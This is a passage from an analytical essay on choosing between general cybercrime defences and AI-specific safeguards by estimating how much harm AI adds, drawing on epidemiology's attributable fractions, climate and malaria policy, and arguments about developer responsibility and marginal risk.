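| $10bn | $510bn | 2.0% | $10.2bn | $3.0bn |
| $36bn | $536bn | 6.7% | $10.7bn | $10.7bn |
| $100bn | $600bn | 16.7% | $12.0bn | $30.0bn |

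The general measure saves between $10 billion and $12 billion in every row, because most of the harm it prevents is baseline harm. The targeted measure's saving is proportional to A, so nearly all the uncertainty about which measure to choose comes from uncertainty about A.

Estimates of A fall on both sides of the $36 billion threshold. At the $67.9 billion estimated by Anterola and colleagues, the targeted measure would save more, $20.4 billion against $11.4 billion for the other measure. That estimate leaves out AI defences, so they also calculated what would remain if defences offset part of the damage AI adds through common crimes such as phishing, where they think defenders' AI is most mature. Offsets of 25, 50 and 75 per cent reduce the total to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion. Only the last is below the threshold.

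But if the defences stop ordinary phishing rather than attacks that AI made possible, the offset applies to D, and A stays at $67.9 billion. The targeted measure then saves $20.4 billion even with the 75 per cent offset, compared with $10.6 billion for the broad measure.

By contrast, the FBI's label covers 4.3 per cent of reported losses, which is below the 6.7 per cent threshold, as are both of the corrected shares worked out earlier. Neither source is reliable enough to show whether the true share is above or below the threshold.

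The threshold is also uncertain. If the general measure cut total harm by 1 per cent instead of 2, the threshold would fall to about $17 billion of AI-enabled harm. If the targeted measure cut AI's part by only 10 per cent, the threshold would rise to $125 billion. It also depends on the baseline. Lukosiute and colleagues give a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion for cybercrime damage. Across that range, the threshold runs from about $7 billion to $71 billion, although the threshold share stays at 6.7 per cent.

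Better estimates of t would have to come from audits. Anterola and colleagues assume that the harm one model adds is proportional to criminals' effective access to it. To bring that harm down from $67.9 billion to $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut criminals' access to about 1.5 per cent of what the public would have, a t of 98.5 per cent. They present this as a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing access scheme meets it. Auditors would need to know how often identity checks let the wrong people through, how often users evade monitoring or jailbreak the model, and how often criminals take over approved accounts. They would also need to know how many of the excluded criminals used another model.

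For engineered epidemics, the targeted measure has a lower threshold to meet, because AI could account for so much of the risk. AI's share is about 85 per cent in Righetti's AI scenario. If DNA screening stopped half of all attacks, AI safeguards of equal cost would have to prevent nearly 60 per cent of the attacks that AI adds to do better.

### Unequal costs and lost defensive benefits

When the measures cost different amounts, one can compare what each saves per dollar. If the general measure costs c_g and the targeted one costs c_t, the general measure saves more per dollar when

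A/H < (g/t) × (c_t/c_g).

Suppose the general measure costs $3 billion a year and the targeted one $1 billion. The threshold share falls by two-thirds to 2.2 per cent, or about $11 billion of AI-enabled harm. If A is $20 billion, the general measure saves $10.4 billion, or about $3.50 per dollar spent, and the targeted measure saves $6 billion, or $6 per dollar spent.

Savings per dollar can still mislead a funder who can buy each measure only once. The general measure costs $2 billion more than the targeted one and prevents $4.4 billion more damage, which is $2.20 for each extra dollar. The funder should therefore buy the targeted measure only if spending the remaining $2 billion elsewhere would save more than $2.20 per dollar. The cost of each measure should also include losses to other people, such as honest customers whose payments arrive late.

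If the targeted measure also forfeits a fraction f of AI-prevented harm, its saving is t × A − f × D, and the general measure wins when

A/H < g/t + (f × D)/(t × H).

With D at $80 billion and no loss of defensive benefit, the threshold is $30 billion of AI-enabled harm. This is a little lower than before because AI has already removed some of the damage that the general measure could have prevented. If the targeted measure forfeits a tenth of the defensive benefit, the threshold rises to about $59 billion. Even a modest loss can therefore change which measure is better. Before paying for a safeguard that restricts a model's cyber skills, a funder should ask how much of the defensive benefit it would forfeit.

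### When nobody knows how much harm AI adds

In this example, costs are again equal with no defensive benefit, and AI-enabled harm has three possible values. Their probabilities, like g and t, are invented.

| AI-enabled harm | Probability | General measure saves | Targeted measure saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $10.0bn | $0 |
| $20bn | 40% | $10.4bn | $6.0bn |
| $300bn | 10% | $16.0bn | $90.0bn |
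| Average: $38bn | | $10.8bn | $11.4bn |

The general measure saves more in nine cases out of ten, but the targeted measure saves slightly more on average because it saves much more in the tenth. Applying the rule to the average of $38 billion gives the same answer, since that figure is above the threshold of $36 billion.

A funder who worries most about very bad years should prefer the targeted measure, because it does best when cybercrime is at its worst. In the $300 billion case, it reduces total harm from $800 billion to $710 billion, while the general measure reduces it only to $784 billion. A funder who wants to be able to show good results will be tempted to choose the general measure.

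The targeted measure's advantage is fragile because it depends on a probability that no one can estimate to within a percentage point. If the chance of the $300 billion case were 9 per cent instead of 10, and the chance of no AI-enabled harm one point higher, the average would be $35 billion and the general measure would be slightly better.

Using the average in the rule also assumes that t is the same in every case. But AI-enabled harm might reach $300 billion because capable open-weight models had spread, in which case safeguards on private models would prevent little of it. If t were 10 per cent in that case and 30 per cent otherwise, the targeted measure would save only $5.4 billion on average, half as much as the general one. A funder should therefore ask whether the safeguard would still work if AI-enabled harm were at its highest.

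### Paying for better information

If the funder could learn the true value of A before choosing, it would pick the general measure in the first two cases and the targeted measure in the third. Its average saving would be

(0.5 × 10) + (0.4 × 10.4) + (0.1 × 90) ≈ $18.2 billion,

compared with $11.4 billion without the information. The difference, about $6.8 billion a year, is what economists call the expected value of perfect information. All of it comes from the cases where A is small. In the $300 billion case the funder would have chosen the targeted measure anyway, so it learns nothing that changes its decision.

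No study will determine A exactly. Suppose a study produces an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where A is $300 billion and in 10 per cent of other cases. More than half of its alarms would be false, but a funder who followed it would save about $16 billion on average. Even a study this poor would be worth $4.6 billion a year.

These amounts are damage prevented, not what a funder should be willing to pay. If each measure costs $1 billion and its savings are proportional to its funding, a perfect answer would be worth up to about $370 million, or 37 per cent of one year's budget. Spending that much leaves $630 million, which at $18.2 of savings per dollar prevents about as much damage as $1 billion does at $11.4. The standing panel that Lukosiute and colleagues propose would presumably cost far less.

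A foundation whose grant has a thousandth of these effects would gain about $6.8 million a year from knowing A, so it could afford much less research. But many funders, companies and governments face the same choice and could share the results, which is a good reason for governments to pay for repeated surveys of victims.

Research on A is worthless to a funder that would make the same choice whatever the answer. A funder that could only ever support the targeted measure might still use A to decide whether to spend its money in another field, but the $6.8 billion calculation would not apply. Learning more about g and t can be as valuable as learning A, and often the only way to do it is to run a measure on a small scale. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* makes a similar case for trying problems that nobody has worked on, since they could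 easily turn out to be more solvable than people think.

Waiting for the study to finish before adopting either measure would be a mistake here. A year without either measure loses $11.4 billion on average, and the better choices made after the study would take about 20 months to make up that loss. It is usually better to start with the measure that looks best and keep the option to switch.

That option can be worth a lot. A funder committed to the targeted measure for five years would save $57 billion on average. If it could learn A after one year and switch, it would save about $84 billion. The reversible version could therefore be nearly a third less effective and still save about as much as the five-year commitment. Some general measures are hard to buy this way, because a bank won't rebuild its payment system for a one-year grant. Some choices about AI, such as releasing a model's weights,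 can't be undone either.

Splitting the budget, often proposed as a way to deal with uncertainty, makes the result steadier, which may matter to a government that faces elections every few years. It doesn't by itself raise the average savings. If each measure's savings are proportional to the money it gets, giving half the budget to each saves about $11.1 billion, slightly less than the targeted measure alone.

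A better reason to split the budget is that the first dollars spent on a measure usually save the most. If half the money buys 70 per cent of a measure's savings, dividing the budget equally saves about $15.5 billion, ignoring a small overlap between the measures. A funder should also consider what other funders are doing. 80,000 Hours recommends that a large group spread out over several problems, and that its members ask which way the group's overall allocation should shift. If other funders have put almost everything into general measures, one foundation can balance the total by putting all its money into targeted ones.

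### Why a larger total does not mean a higher priority

How much damage the next dollar prevents matters more than the size of the whole problem, because no single funder will solve all of it. People often lack a direct estimate of this, so some philanthropists use the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, the research project that became the foundation Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, adopted it.

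Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, uses the three criteria informally. Under its old name, it described importance as how many individuals an issue affects and how deeply. It looks for problems that get little attention from others, particularly other major philanthropists, and where a funder has clear ways to make significant progress.

80,000 Hours defines the criteria so that they multiply. Scale is the good done by solving the problem, solvability is the fraction of it that doubling the resources would solve, and neglectedness depends on how much people already spend. In full:

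good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The middle terms cancel, which leaves good done divided by extra dollars.

Cybercrime illustrates how spending on a smaller problem can prevent more damage per dollar. The world spends roughly $100 billion a year on defence against cybercrime. If doubling that spending would prevent a fifth of the $500 billion in damage, the extra $100 billion would save $100 billion, or $1 per dollar. Suppose AI-enabled harm is $10 billion, companies spend $500 million a year on safeguards against it, and doubling that spending would also prevent a fifth of the harm. The extra $500 million would then save $2 billion, or $4 per dollar, although the problem is fifty times smaller. Apart from the $100 billion spent on defence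 and the $500 billion in damage, these figures are invented.

Existing spending matters because people tend to take the cheapest opportunities first, so returns diminish. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes a fund against lead exposure that spent $42 million in its first year and more than tripled the rate of philanthropic spending on the problem. The same $42 million would raise the world's spending on cyber defence by about 0.04 per cent.

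Neglectedness is only a good sign if others have neglected the problem for bad reasons, as 80,000 Hours points out. Companies may spend little on a safeguard because it doesn't work. The $500 million figure also makes AI-enabled cybercrime look more neglected than it is, because ordinary firewalls and backups protect against criminals who use AI too. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. It usually leaves indirect effort out of the spending figure and lowers solvability to compensate, because others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. If doubling spending on the safeguards removed only 4 per cent of AI-enabled harm, each extra dollar would save 80 cents, less than a dollar spent on general defence.

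*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most problems differ in solvability by less than a factor of 100 if returns are roughly logarithmic. Problems with no feasible plan are an exception. This exception is common for a particular organisation, since a developer cannot hold a bank transfer and a bank cannot change what a chatbot refuses. Each organisation should therefore use the g and t that it could achieve itself. If g is zero for a developer, the rule selects the targeted measure even when AI's part is tiny, though the developer may be able to prevent more damage by helping defenders.

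These comparisons also depend on how narrowly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of it. AI-enabled cybercrime has the same advantage over cybercrime as a whole. It would be fairer to compare work on AI-enabled cybercrime with one specific measure against cybercrime of all kinds, such as keeping rural hospitals' software up to date, which may do far more per dollar than the average for all cyber defence.

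80,000 Hours scores the three factors on a logarithmic scale where two points mean a factor of ten, and treats a difference of three points or less (a factor of up to about 30) as a close call. The fourfold advantage in the cybercrime example is just over one point, which is too small to rank the two options with any confidence. Where people can estimate directly what an extra dollar would save, 80,000 Hours considers it sensible to compare those estimates instead. That is possible for payment delays, where a trial could measure the effect, but harder for a campaign to change the law.

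### Common errors

The most common error is probably to compare the total harm with the part AI adds, rather than the savings from each measure. With the invented values of g and t, the general measure saves only 3.4 times as much as the targeted one, so it doesn't deserve fifty times as much attention just because cybercrime costs $500 billion and AI adds perhaps $10 billion of that. At the threshold, the two measures save the same amount even though the total is 15 times AI's part. Some advocates of AI safeguards make the opposite mistake and compare all AI-enabled harm with what a general measure would prevent, as if safeguards could remove all of AI's part.

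A related mistake is to divide the scale of one problem by the spending on another. For example, dividing the $500 billion in damage from all cybercrime by the $500 million spent on AI safeguards gives a meaningless ratio of 1,000 to 1.

Funders also use average cost-effectiveness when they need the marginal figure. Suppose a bank's fraud team costs $10 million a year and prevents $100 million in losses. If the team already phones the customers most at risk, spending another $10 million on calls might prevent only $15 million more in losses, not the additional $100 million a funder may expect from the average. Cotton-Barratt recommends comparing what would happen with the extra investment and without it.

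A funder that supports both kinds of measure can easily count the same reduction in risk twice. In Righetti's AI scenario, the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic is 1.05 per cent, of which AI adds 0.9 percentage points. DNA screening that stops half of all attacks would remove 0.525 points, and AI safeguards that prevent half of AI's part would remove 0.45. These add up to 0.975, but together the measures would remove only 0.75 points, because screening would have stopped half of the attacks that the safeguards prevent. The funder can also count neglectedness twice. If g and t are estimates of what the next grant will achieve, they already reflect how much others have spent, so the funder shouldn't give the targeted measure extra credit for being neglected.

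Finally, people often treat uncertain amounts as zero. A funder who leaves out AI-enabled harm because nobody has measured it is in effect estimating it at zero. In the three-case example, that would mean planning for $0 when the average is $38 billion. Using the most likely value gives the same answer, since the most likely case is $0. Unmeasured benefits, such as the harm that AI prevents, can be left out in the same way. For both, a rough estimate with a wide range would be better, provided the funder checks whether the decision changes within that range.

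## The same choice in public health and climate policy

Epidemiologists have made estimates of this kind since the 1950s. A health department that wants to reduce lung cancer needs to know how many cases smoking causes, just as a foundation needs to know how much fraud AI adds. Climate policy is an even closer parallel, because people have long argued over whether to fight malaria itself or the warming that may make it worse.

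### What a cause accounts for

In 1953 Morton Levin proposed a formula for the share of a disease that one cause accounts for, now called the population attributable fraction. According to *An Intuitive Approach to Understanding the Attributable Fraction of Disease*, it is still the most popular formula for the purpose, partly because it needs only two numbers. One is the proportion of people exposed to the cause (p). The other is the relative risk (RR), which is the risk of disease among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else. The formula is

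attributable fraction = p × (RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p × (RR − 1)).

Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, of whom 20,000 smoke. Over ten years, 1 in 1,000 non-smokers and 10 in 1,000 smokers develop lung cancer, so p is 0.2 and RR is 10:

(0.2 × 9) ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 9) = 1.8 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 64%

Counting cases gives the same answer. The town has 80 cases among non-smokers and 200 among smokers, or 280 in all. If nobody had smoked, there would have been 100, so smoking accounts for 180 of the 280. The 100 cases correspond to B and the 180 to A, and the AI share is the same kind of fraction as 180/280.

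The formula assumes that smokers would have had the same risk as non-smokers if they had not smoked. If smokers are also more likely to work in dusty mines, the formula counts some of the damage done by dust as damage from smoking. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction*, propose ways to correct this kind of error. Comparing scammers who use chatbots with those who don't would lead to the same kind of error, since the better-organised gangs probably adopted chatbots sooner and would have stolen more anyway.

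"Attributable" is also ambiguous, as Greenland and Robins (1988) show in *Conceptual problems in the definition and interpretation of attributable fractions*. In their example, 24 people exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test develop leukaemia within 20 years, but only 18 would have done so without the radiation. The radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have harmed all 24 people by bringing their leukaemia forward by five years, although 18 of them would still have fallen ill within the 20 years without it. Either way, six of the 24 cases are extra, so what Greenland and Robins call the excess fraction is 25 per cent. But the radiation could have harmed 25 per cent of these people or all of them, and we can't tell which from the number of cases.

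A yearly count of cybercrime can miss harm in the same way. If AI lets a gang break into a hospital's network in March instead of October, the count for that year stays the same, but the gang has the patients' records for seven more months.

### Why the shares can add up to more than 100 per cent

Ferguson and colleagues describe the attributable fraction as useful for choosing which risk factors to target. It is a much worse guide to how much to spend on each. Greenland and Robins point out that some workers develop lung cancer only because they both smoke and breathe in asbestos. These cases count towards both the smoking fraction and the asbestos fraction.

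Suppose 50 in every 10,000 workers exposed to both smoking and asbestos get lung cancer, compared with 10 for smoking alone, 5 for asbestos alone and 1 for neither. Without asbestos, 40 of the 50 cases would disappear, so asbestos accounts for 80 per cent. Without smoking, 45 would disappear, so smoking accounts for 90 per cent. The percentages add up to 170 because 36 of the cases require both exposures, so removing either one would prevent them.

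A health department can't use these fractions to divide its budget, because 80 per cent for asbestos and 90 per cent for smoking add up to more than the whole. Scaling them down to fit wouldn't help much, because neither fraction reflects the cost of removing the cause. The value of each measure also depends on the other. After the asbestos is removed, a campaign against smoking can prevent at most 9 of these cases instead of 45.

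Many frauds have several necessary causes too. A single fraud may require a chatbot, a stolen list of phone numbers and a bank that pays out immediately. Each of these accounts for 100 per cent of the loss, because the fraud would fail without it, so it is sensible for a funder to target whichever one it can remove most cheaply.

The fractions also vary between populations. Greenland and Robins mention the gene for phenylketonuria, which can cause severe intellectual disability only when a person eats enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population that eats very little of it, the gene's attributable fraction is close to zero. Similarly, AI's share of the risk of engineered epidemics could fall without any change in AI if DNA companies learned to stop novices more reliably than experts.

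### What a measure can still prevent

Attributable fractions describe harm that past exposure has caused, but a budget can only reduce future harm. *On the comparable quantification of health risks* (Murray and Lopez, 1999) therefore distinguishes attributable burden from avoidable burden. Attributable burden is the difference between the disease people have now and the disease they would have had under a different pattern of exposure. Avoidable burden is the reduction in future disease if exposure falls from its current level. The 2015 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, uses the same definitions.

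An anti-smoking campaign can prevent far fewer cases than smoking causes. Suppose a campaign in the town persuades one smoker in ten to quit, and quitting halves a smoker's added risk over the next ten years. If nothing else changes, the campaign prevents 180 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 9 of the 180 cases due to smoking. That is about 3 per cent of all cases, although smoking accounts for 64 per cent.

Both quantities depend on the level of exposure used for comparison with the present. That level need not be zero, which would be absurd for something like blood pressure. Murray and Lopez list four options: the exposure that gives the lowest risk in theory, the lowest plausible risk, the lowest feasible risk, or the lowest risk that is cost-effective to reach. They recommend the plausible minimum for future studies.

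AI-enabled harm, as defined here, is measured against a theoretical world in which nobody uses AI. No funder can bring about that world, because criminals can already run open-weight models on their own computers. A funder can prevent only the avoidable part of the harm, t × A, which may be a small fraction of A.

### Goklany's argument about climate change

Indur Goklany, an American policy analyst, applied similar reasoning in *What to Do about Climate Change* (2008), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He considered deaths from hunger, malaria and coastal flooding, which warming can increase but which would happen without it too. Cutting emissions prevents only the deaths that warming adds, while mosquito nets, better crops and flood defences can also prevent deaths that would happen anyway.

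Goklany estimated that halting climate change would reduce deaths from these causes by 4 to 10 per cent in 2085. Measures aimed directly at the three threats would reduce them by 50 to 75 per cent, at a fraction of the cost. The g/t rule clearly favours the direct measures, even though he assumed that the targeted measure, halting climate change, would work perfectly (a t of 100 per cent). If warming's share of the deaths were twice his estimate, the direct measures would still prevent more than twice as many deaths as halting climate change.

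One reply is that warming grows and is hard to reverse. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted this year will still be warming the planet in a century, but a funder that buys no mosquito nets this year can buy them next year, though that won't help the children who die in the meantime. Goklany's estimate already includes the growth in warming up to 2085, so this reply is strongest for damage after that date. It is weaker for a disease that direct measures could eliminate, because warming can't add cases once the disease is gone.

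Critics also object that warming acts on many harms at once. Suppose it adds 30 deaths to each of ten diseases, and a programme against one of those diseases prevents 120 deaths. A measure that halves the effect of warming prevents only 15 deaths from that disease, so it looks one-eighth as effective, but it prevents 150 deaths across all ten. This seems to me the best reply, but general measures can have wide effects too. A clinic that treats malaria also treats pneumonia, and Goklany argued that economic development helps people cope with almost any threat.

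Climate policy and public health do not always compete for the same money. Governments cut emissions largely through taxes and regulations whose costs fall on people who burn fuel, and abolishing a carbon tax would not fund malaria clinics. The two do compete within an aid budget or a foundation, where money spent on one project is unavailable for another.

### Malaria in Africa

Goklany had to rely on projections, but *The past and future impact of climate change on childhood malaria* (Carlson, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) estimates how warming has already affected malaria in sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers used 50,425 surveys from 1900 to 2016 of how many children had the parasite in their blood. They estimated how infection varies with temperature by comparing the same places in hotter and cooler months, allowing for regional seasons and periods of intensive malaria control. The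 infection rate peaks at about 25 °C and is about 8 percentage points lower at temperatures 10 degrees above or below that. They then used ten climate models to compare the real climate of 2010–2014 with a simulated one without human influence.

| Region | Extra infected children per 1,000 due to warming | 95% interval | Chance that warming increased malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | +6.0 | −2.4 to 16.1 | 91% |
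| East Africa | +3.2 | −3.0 to 10.0 | 84% |
| East Africa above 1 km | +8.1 | −0.7 to 18.8 | 94% |
| Central Africa | +1.7 | −3.0 to 7.0 | 75% |
| West Africa | −4.0 | −9.6 to 0.4 | 4% |
| All sub-Saharan Africa | +0.7 | −4.1 to 6.0 | 59% |

The net effect is about one extra case per 1,000 children. Decreases in West Africa, which is often too hot already, offset increases of 10 to 20 per 1,000 in parts of the Ethiopian highlands, which used to be too cold for much malaria. In *Climate change is driving a 'shift' in childhood malaria risk across Africa* (Tandon, 2026), Carlson said this was the first study to give a confident answer in the debate over the East African highlands. That slightly overstates the result, since every interval in the table includes zero, but a 94 per cent chance of an increase is good evidence.

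Control programmes have mattered far more than warming. The proportion of infected children fell from 40 per cent in 1900–1929 to 24 per cent in 2010–2015, a drop more than 200 times as large as the effect of warming. Carlson and colleagues estimate that infections were 34 per 1,000 lower on average during the programmes of 2000–2015. Their estimate includes the effect of everything else that improved across the continent in those years, so the programmes' true effect may be smaller. The 0.7 infections per 1,000 attributed to warming are 0.3 per cent of the infections in 2010–2015. A programme that cut malaria by 1 per cent would have prevented more cases than eliminating the entire effect of warming.

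For malaria alone, Goklany's conclusion holds, and the projections suggest that cutting emissions could even do harm. By 2100, warming would prevent about 20 cases per 1,000 children across the continent if emissions are high, but only 1 if they are low. Emission cuts reduce warming everywhere, so preventing the increase in the highlands also means losing the decrease in West Africa. Keeping warming below 2 °C instead of letting it reach 3 °C would still prevent about 5 cases per 1,000 in southern Africa and the East African highlands, though that estimate is very uncertain.

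Carlson and his co-authors don't treat this as a reason to burn more coal. Carleton told the science magazine Eos that less malaria in a very hot region doesn't mean better health overall, because extreme heat brings many other threats. *Health losses attributed to anthropogenic climate change* (2025) uses an estimate that climate change causes 18 per cent of dengue cases, which would be about 3,900 deaths a year. Malaria kills nearly thirty times as many people as dengue, but if malaria deaths rise in proportion to infections, the central estimate is that warming adds only about 2,000 of them a year. Judging emission cuts by malaria alone would therefore miss most of their benefit.

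In *Projected impacts of climate change on malaria in Africa*, Symons, Moran and colleagues (2026) project much more harm, with 532,000 additional deaths over 25 years under current climate pledges (Tandon, 2026, *Climate change could lead to 500,000 ‘additional’ malaria deaths in Africa*). In their model, 93 per cent of these deaths come from floods and cyclones that destroy houses and mosquito nets and cut people off from clinics. Temperature and rainfall hardly change the number of cases. Carlson and colleagues probably capture little of the harm from floods and cyclones, because their measure of flooding is a month of unusually heavy rain and they follow its effects for only three months.

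Even 532,000 deaths over 25 years is about 21,000 a year, or 3.5 per cent of the 610,000 people malaria killed in 2024. Direct measures against malaria would still be the better choice. But Symons and colleagues point out that warming can make those measures less effective, which a simple comparison leaves out. The g/t rule treats g as fixed, but here warming, the cause that the targeted measure addresses, also reduces g. One remedy is to make malaria control sturdier, for example by supplying health workers with medicine before floods arrive.

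### How far the comparison applies to AI

AI could weaken general measures against fraud in a similar way. If criminals use cloned voices to impersonate bank staff, customers may stop believing real calls from staff during a payment delay. A foundation that funds payment delays should therefore ask how well they would work against fraudsters with better AI, not just how well they work now.

A fair comparison also counts every class of harm a measure prevents. A developer that improves its monitoring to catch scammers may also catch people who write malware, so a comparison limited to fraud could undervalue the monitoring. The same goes for better login security, which protects people from more than one crime.

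The African study also suggests using estimates of AI's effect to decide where to act first, a question largely separate from the choice between general and targeted measures. Carleton wants health officials to prepare places where malaria has never been a priority but may soon spread. Similarly, if AI turned out to increase investment fraud much more than other scams, banks could direct their extra checks at investment fraud first.

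The evidence is much harder to copy. Malaria has a measured baseline because doctors tested children's blood long before most of the warming happened. Researchers could also check their result against laboratory work, which had predicted that malaria would peak near 25 °C. Fraud has no comparable record, and there is no measure of AI comparable to temperature. The nearest equivalent to an unusually cool month might be a day when a popular chatbot is down, but criminals could use another one.

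Malaria programmes also have proven tools. Carlson and colleagues cite evidence that four doses of the new R21 vaccine could prevent between a third and a half of malaria cases in children under five. Payment delays and chatbot safeguards lack such evidence, so for fraud both g and t are largely guesses. The result of Goklany's comparison can hold despite large errors because the gap between his two options is so wide. In the cybercrime example, changing g by one percentage point halved the threshold.

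The biggest difference is that AI's effect changes much faster than warming's. Carlson and colleagues published their estimate for 2010–2014 in 2026, and the delay hardly matters, because warming took more than a century to add one case per 1,000 children. An estimate of AI's effect in 2014 would not cover chatbots. Even one from early 2026 could already be out of date, since no model had completed the British AI Security Institute's simulated network attack before that April. Researchers who want to give funders a usable estimate of AI's share of the harm will have to update it at least every year, which is faster than malaria researchers have ever had to work.

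## Holding a developer responsible for the harm it adds

If AI added only 1 per cent to fraud, a foundation could reasonably spend its money on something else. The company whose chatbot added that 1 per cent is in a different position, because it helped cause the harm and can change the product.

Suppose the company has $1 million to spend. Better monitoring of its chatbot would prevent $3 million of fraud by its own users. Giving the money to rural hospitals for software updates would prevent $6 million of damage by hackers who have nothing to do with the company. A funder who follows the rule for comparing measures would choose the hospitals, but most people would say the company should fix its chatbot first. Similarly, a driver who injures a cyclist owes the cyclist's medical bills and can't settle the debt by giving the money to a malaria charity, even if the charity would do more good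 with it.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Most people think the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. A company that releases a chatbot which helps fraudsters leaves some people worse off than if the company had never existed, while a foundation that declines to fund payment delays does not. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, doubt that this difference matters in itself, since the victim loses the same savings either way. But they can still want companies to deal with the harm they add first, because a company usually knows its product better than anyone else.

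Whether someone caused a harm or only failed to prevent it depends partly on what they already owed the victim. A passer-by who sees a bank customer about to pay a fraudster and says nothing has failed to help. But if the bank had promised to phone the customer about suspicious payments and didn't, it seems natural to say the bank harmed the customer, even though it also did nothing.

A developer's part in a fraud is indirect, since the fraudster chose to commit it. Koessler and colleagues note that under criminal law and the law on compensation for harm, causing harm is not enough to make someone responsible for it. They think limits on developers are most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company, such as one that built a product on the model, can be held accountable. This reasoning applies much more strongly to a model that teaches novices to make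 a virus than to one that corrects a scammer's spelling.

Under the polluter-pays principle in environmental law, whoever causes pollution bears the cost of preventing it or cleaning it up. The economic reason for this principle also applies to chatbots. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million and prevents $5 million in fraud losses. The victims bear those losses, so the developer saves nothing by buying the safeguard. The developer would buy it if it had to pay for the losses itself.

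The developer should pay only for the loss its product added, though a court would struggle to estimate that amount. Making developers pay for the whole loss would be simpler, but it would give banks and customers less reason to be careful.

A developer might also ask for credit for the harm its product prevents. A funder can subtract D from A because it cares about the total, but the subtraction doesn't cancel what the developer owes the people its product harms, because the people it helps are different. For example, a company whose factory poisons one village's well still owes that village something after building a clinic in another.

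Control is the other reason to hold developers responsible. No foundation or bank can change what a company's chatbot refuses. The company can, but it gives up most of that control if it publishes the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that there are no settled norms for dividing responsibility between the developer of an open model and its users. Giving up control voluntarily doesn't seem like much of an excuse, but it does move the developer's responsibility to before the release, when the developer can still decide what to publish.

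### When someone else would have done it anyway

Under the but-for test, a model adds a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. This test works badly when there are several similar models. Suppose a scammer uses one company's chatbot to steal $10,000 from a retired teacher. If that chatbot had refused, he would have used a rival's and stolen the same amount, so by the but-for test the first company added nothing. The rival added nothing either, because the scammer never used its chatbot, yet he could not have stolen the money if both chatbots had refused.

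Philosophers call this preemption. One solution is to hold the rival's behaviour fixed. The rival's chatbot played no part in the actual theft, so we compare that theft with a case in which the first company's chatbot refuses and the rival's still plays no part. In that case the teacher keeps her $10,000, so the first company's contribution is $10,000. This comparison identifies whose product took part in the theft, but a funder shouldn't use it to predict what would have happened if the first chatbot had refused. If the scammer would have switched to the rival, paying for safeguards on one chatbot saves nothing.

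It can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the scammer would otherwise have used the rival's more persuasive chatbot to steal $15,000. The first company's chatbot still directly contributes to a $10,000 loss, but the teacher ends up $5,000 better off than without it. Whether that excuses the company seems to depend on why it acted. A surgeon can be excused for amputating a leg because the aim is to save the patient's life. A pickpocket who robs a tourist before a greedier thief does has no such excuse. A developer who says that the world is safer with its model than with a competitor's is making the surgeon's excuse, and would have to show that its model replaced a more dangerous one rather than just giving scammers a second choice.

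Preemption already matters for company policy. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Meta published in February 2025. Under that framework, a Meta model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies released models that could each help a terrorist equally well, neither model would meet this definition.

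Some courts have dealt with the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma. If one mine had protected him, he would still have fallen ill because of the other four. Each company can therefore say that its negligence made no difference, and by the but-for test all five are right. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

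### From open models to general policy

In AI policy, a model's marginal risk is the harm it adds relative to some comparison. The idea became prominent in the debate over open models. Kapoor and colleagues' paper is the usual reference, but *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that an earlier policy brief by some of the same authors had already recommended the idea. The question in that brief was how much risk open models add compared with closed models or existing technology.

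Kapoor and colleagues wanted to settle arguments in which each side had a different comparison in mind. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, for example, but so can the internet. They proposed six steps for any claim about misuse:

1. Say who would misuse the model, and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
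5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier studies they checked were incomplete by this standard. They say this leaves those studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but stress that it doesn't make them wrong.

They also worked through two cases themselves. In early 2024, they judged that open models added little risk when used to search software for flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI as well. This assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have since become much better at finding flaws, so the analysis should be repeated.

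The other case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made these with Photoshop for years, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added considerable risk despite this large baseline, because they made it much easier for people without technical skill to produce images of a particular person.

Koessler and colleagues considered using marginal risk to set limits on advanced AI in general. Where AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, they would usually limit the increase rather than the total. They want the increase stated as an absolute amount rather than as a percentage. If the limit were a 1 per cent increase, a model could add $5 billion a year to cybercrime damage of $500 billion. For engineered epidemics, with a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, the same limit would allow only 0.003 percentage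 points. A new risk created by AI, such as a system escaping human control, has no earlier level to subtract.

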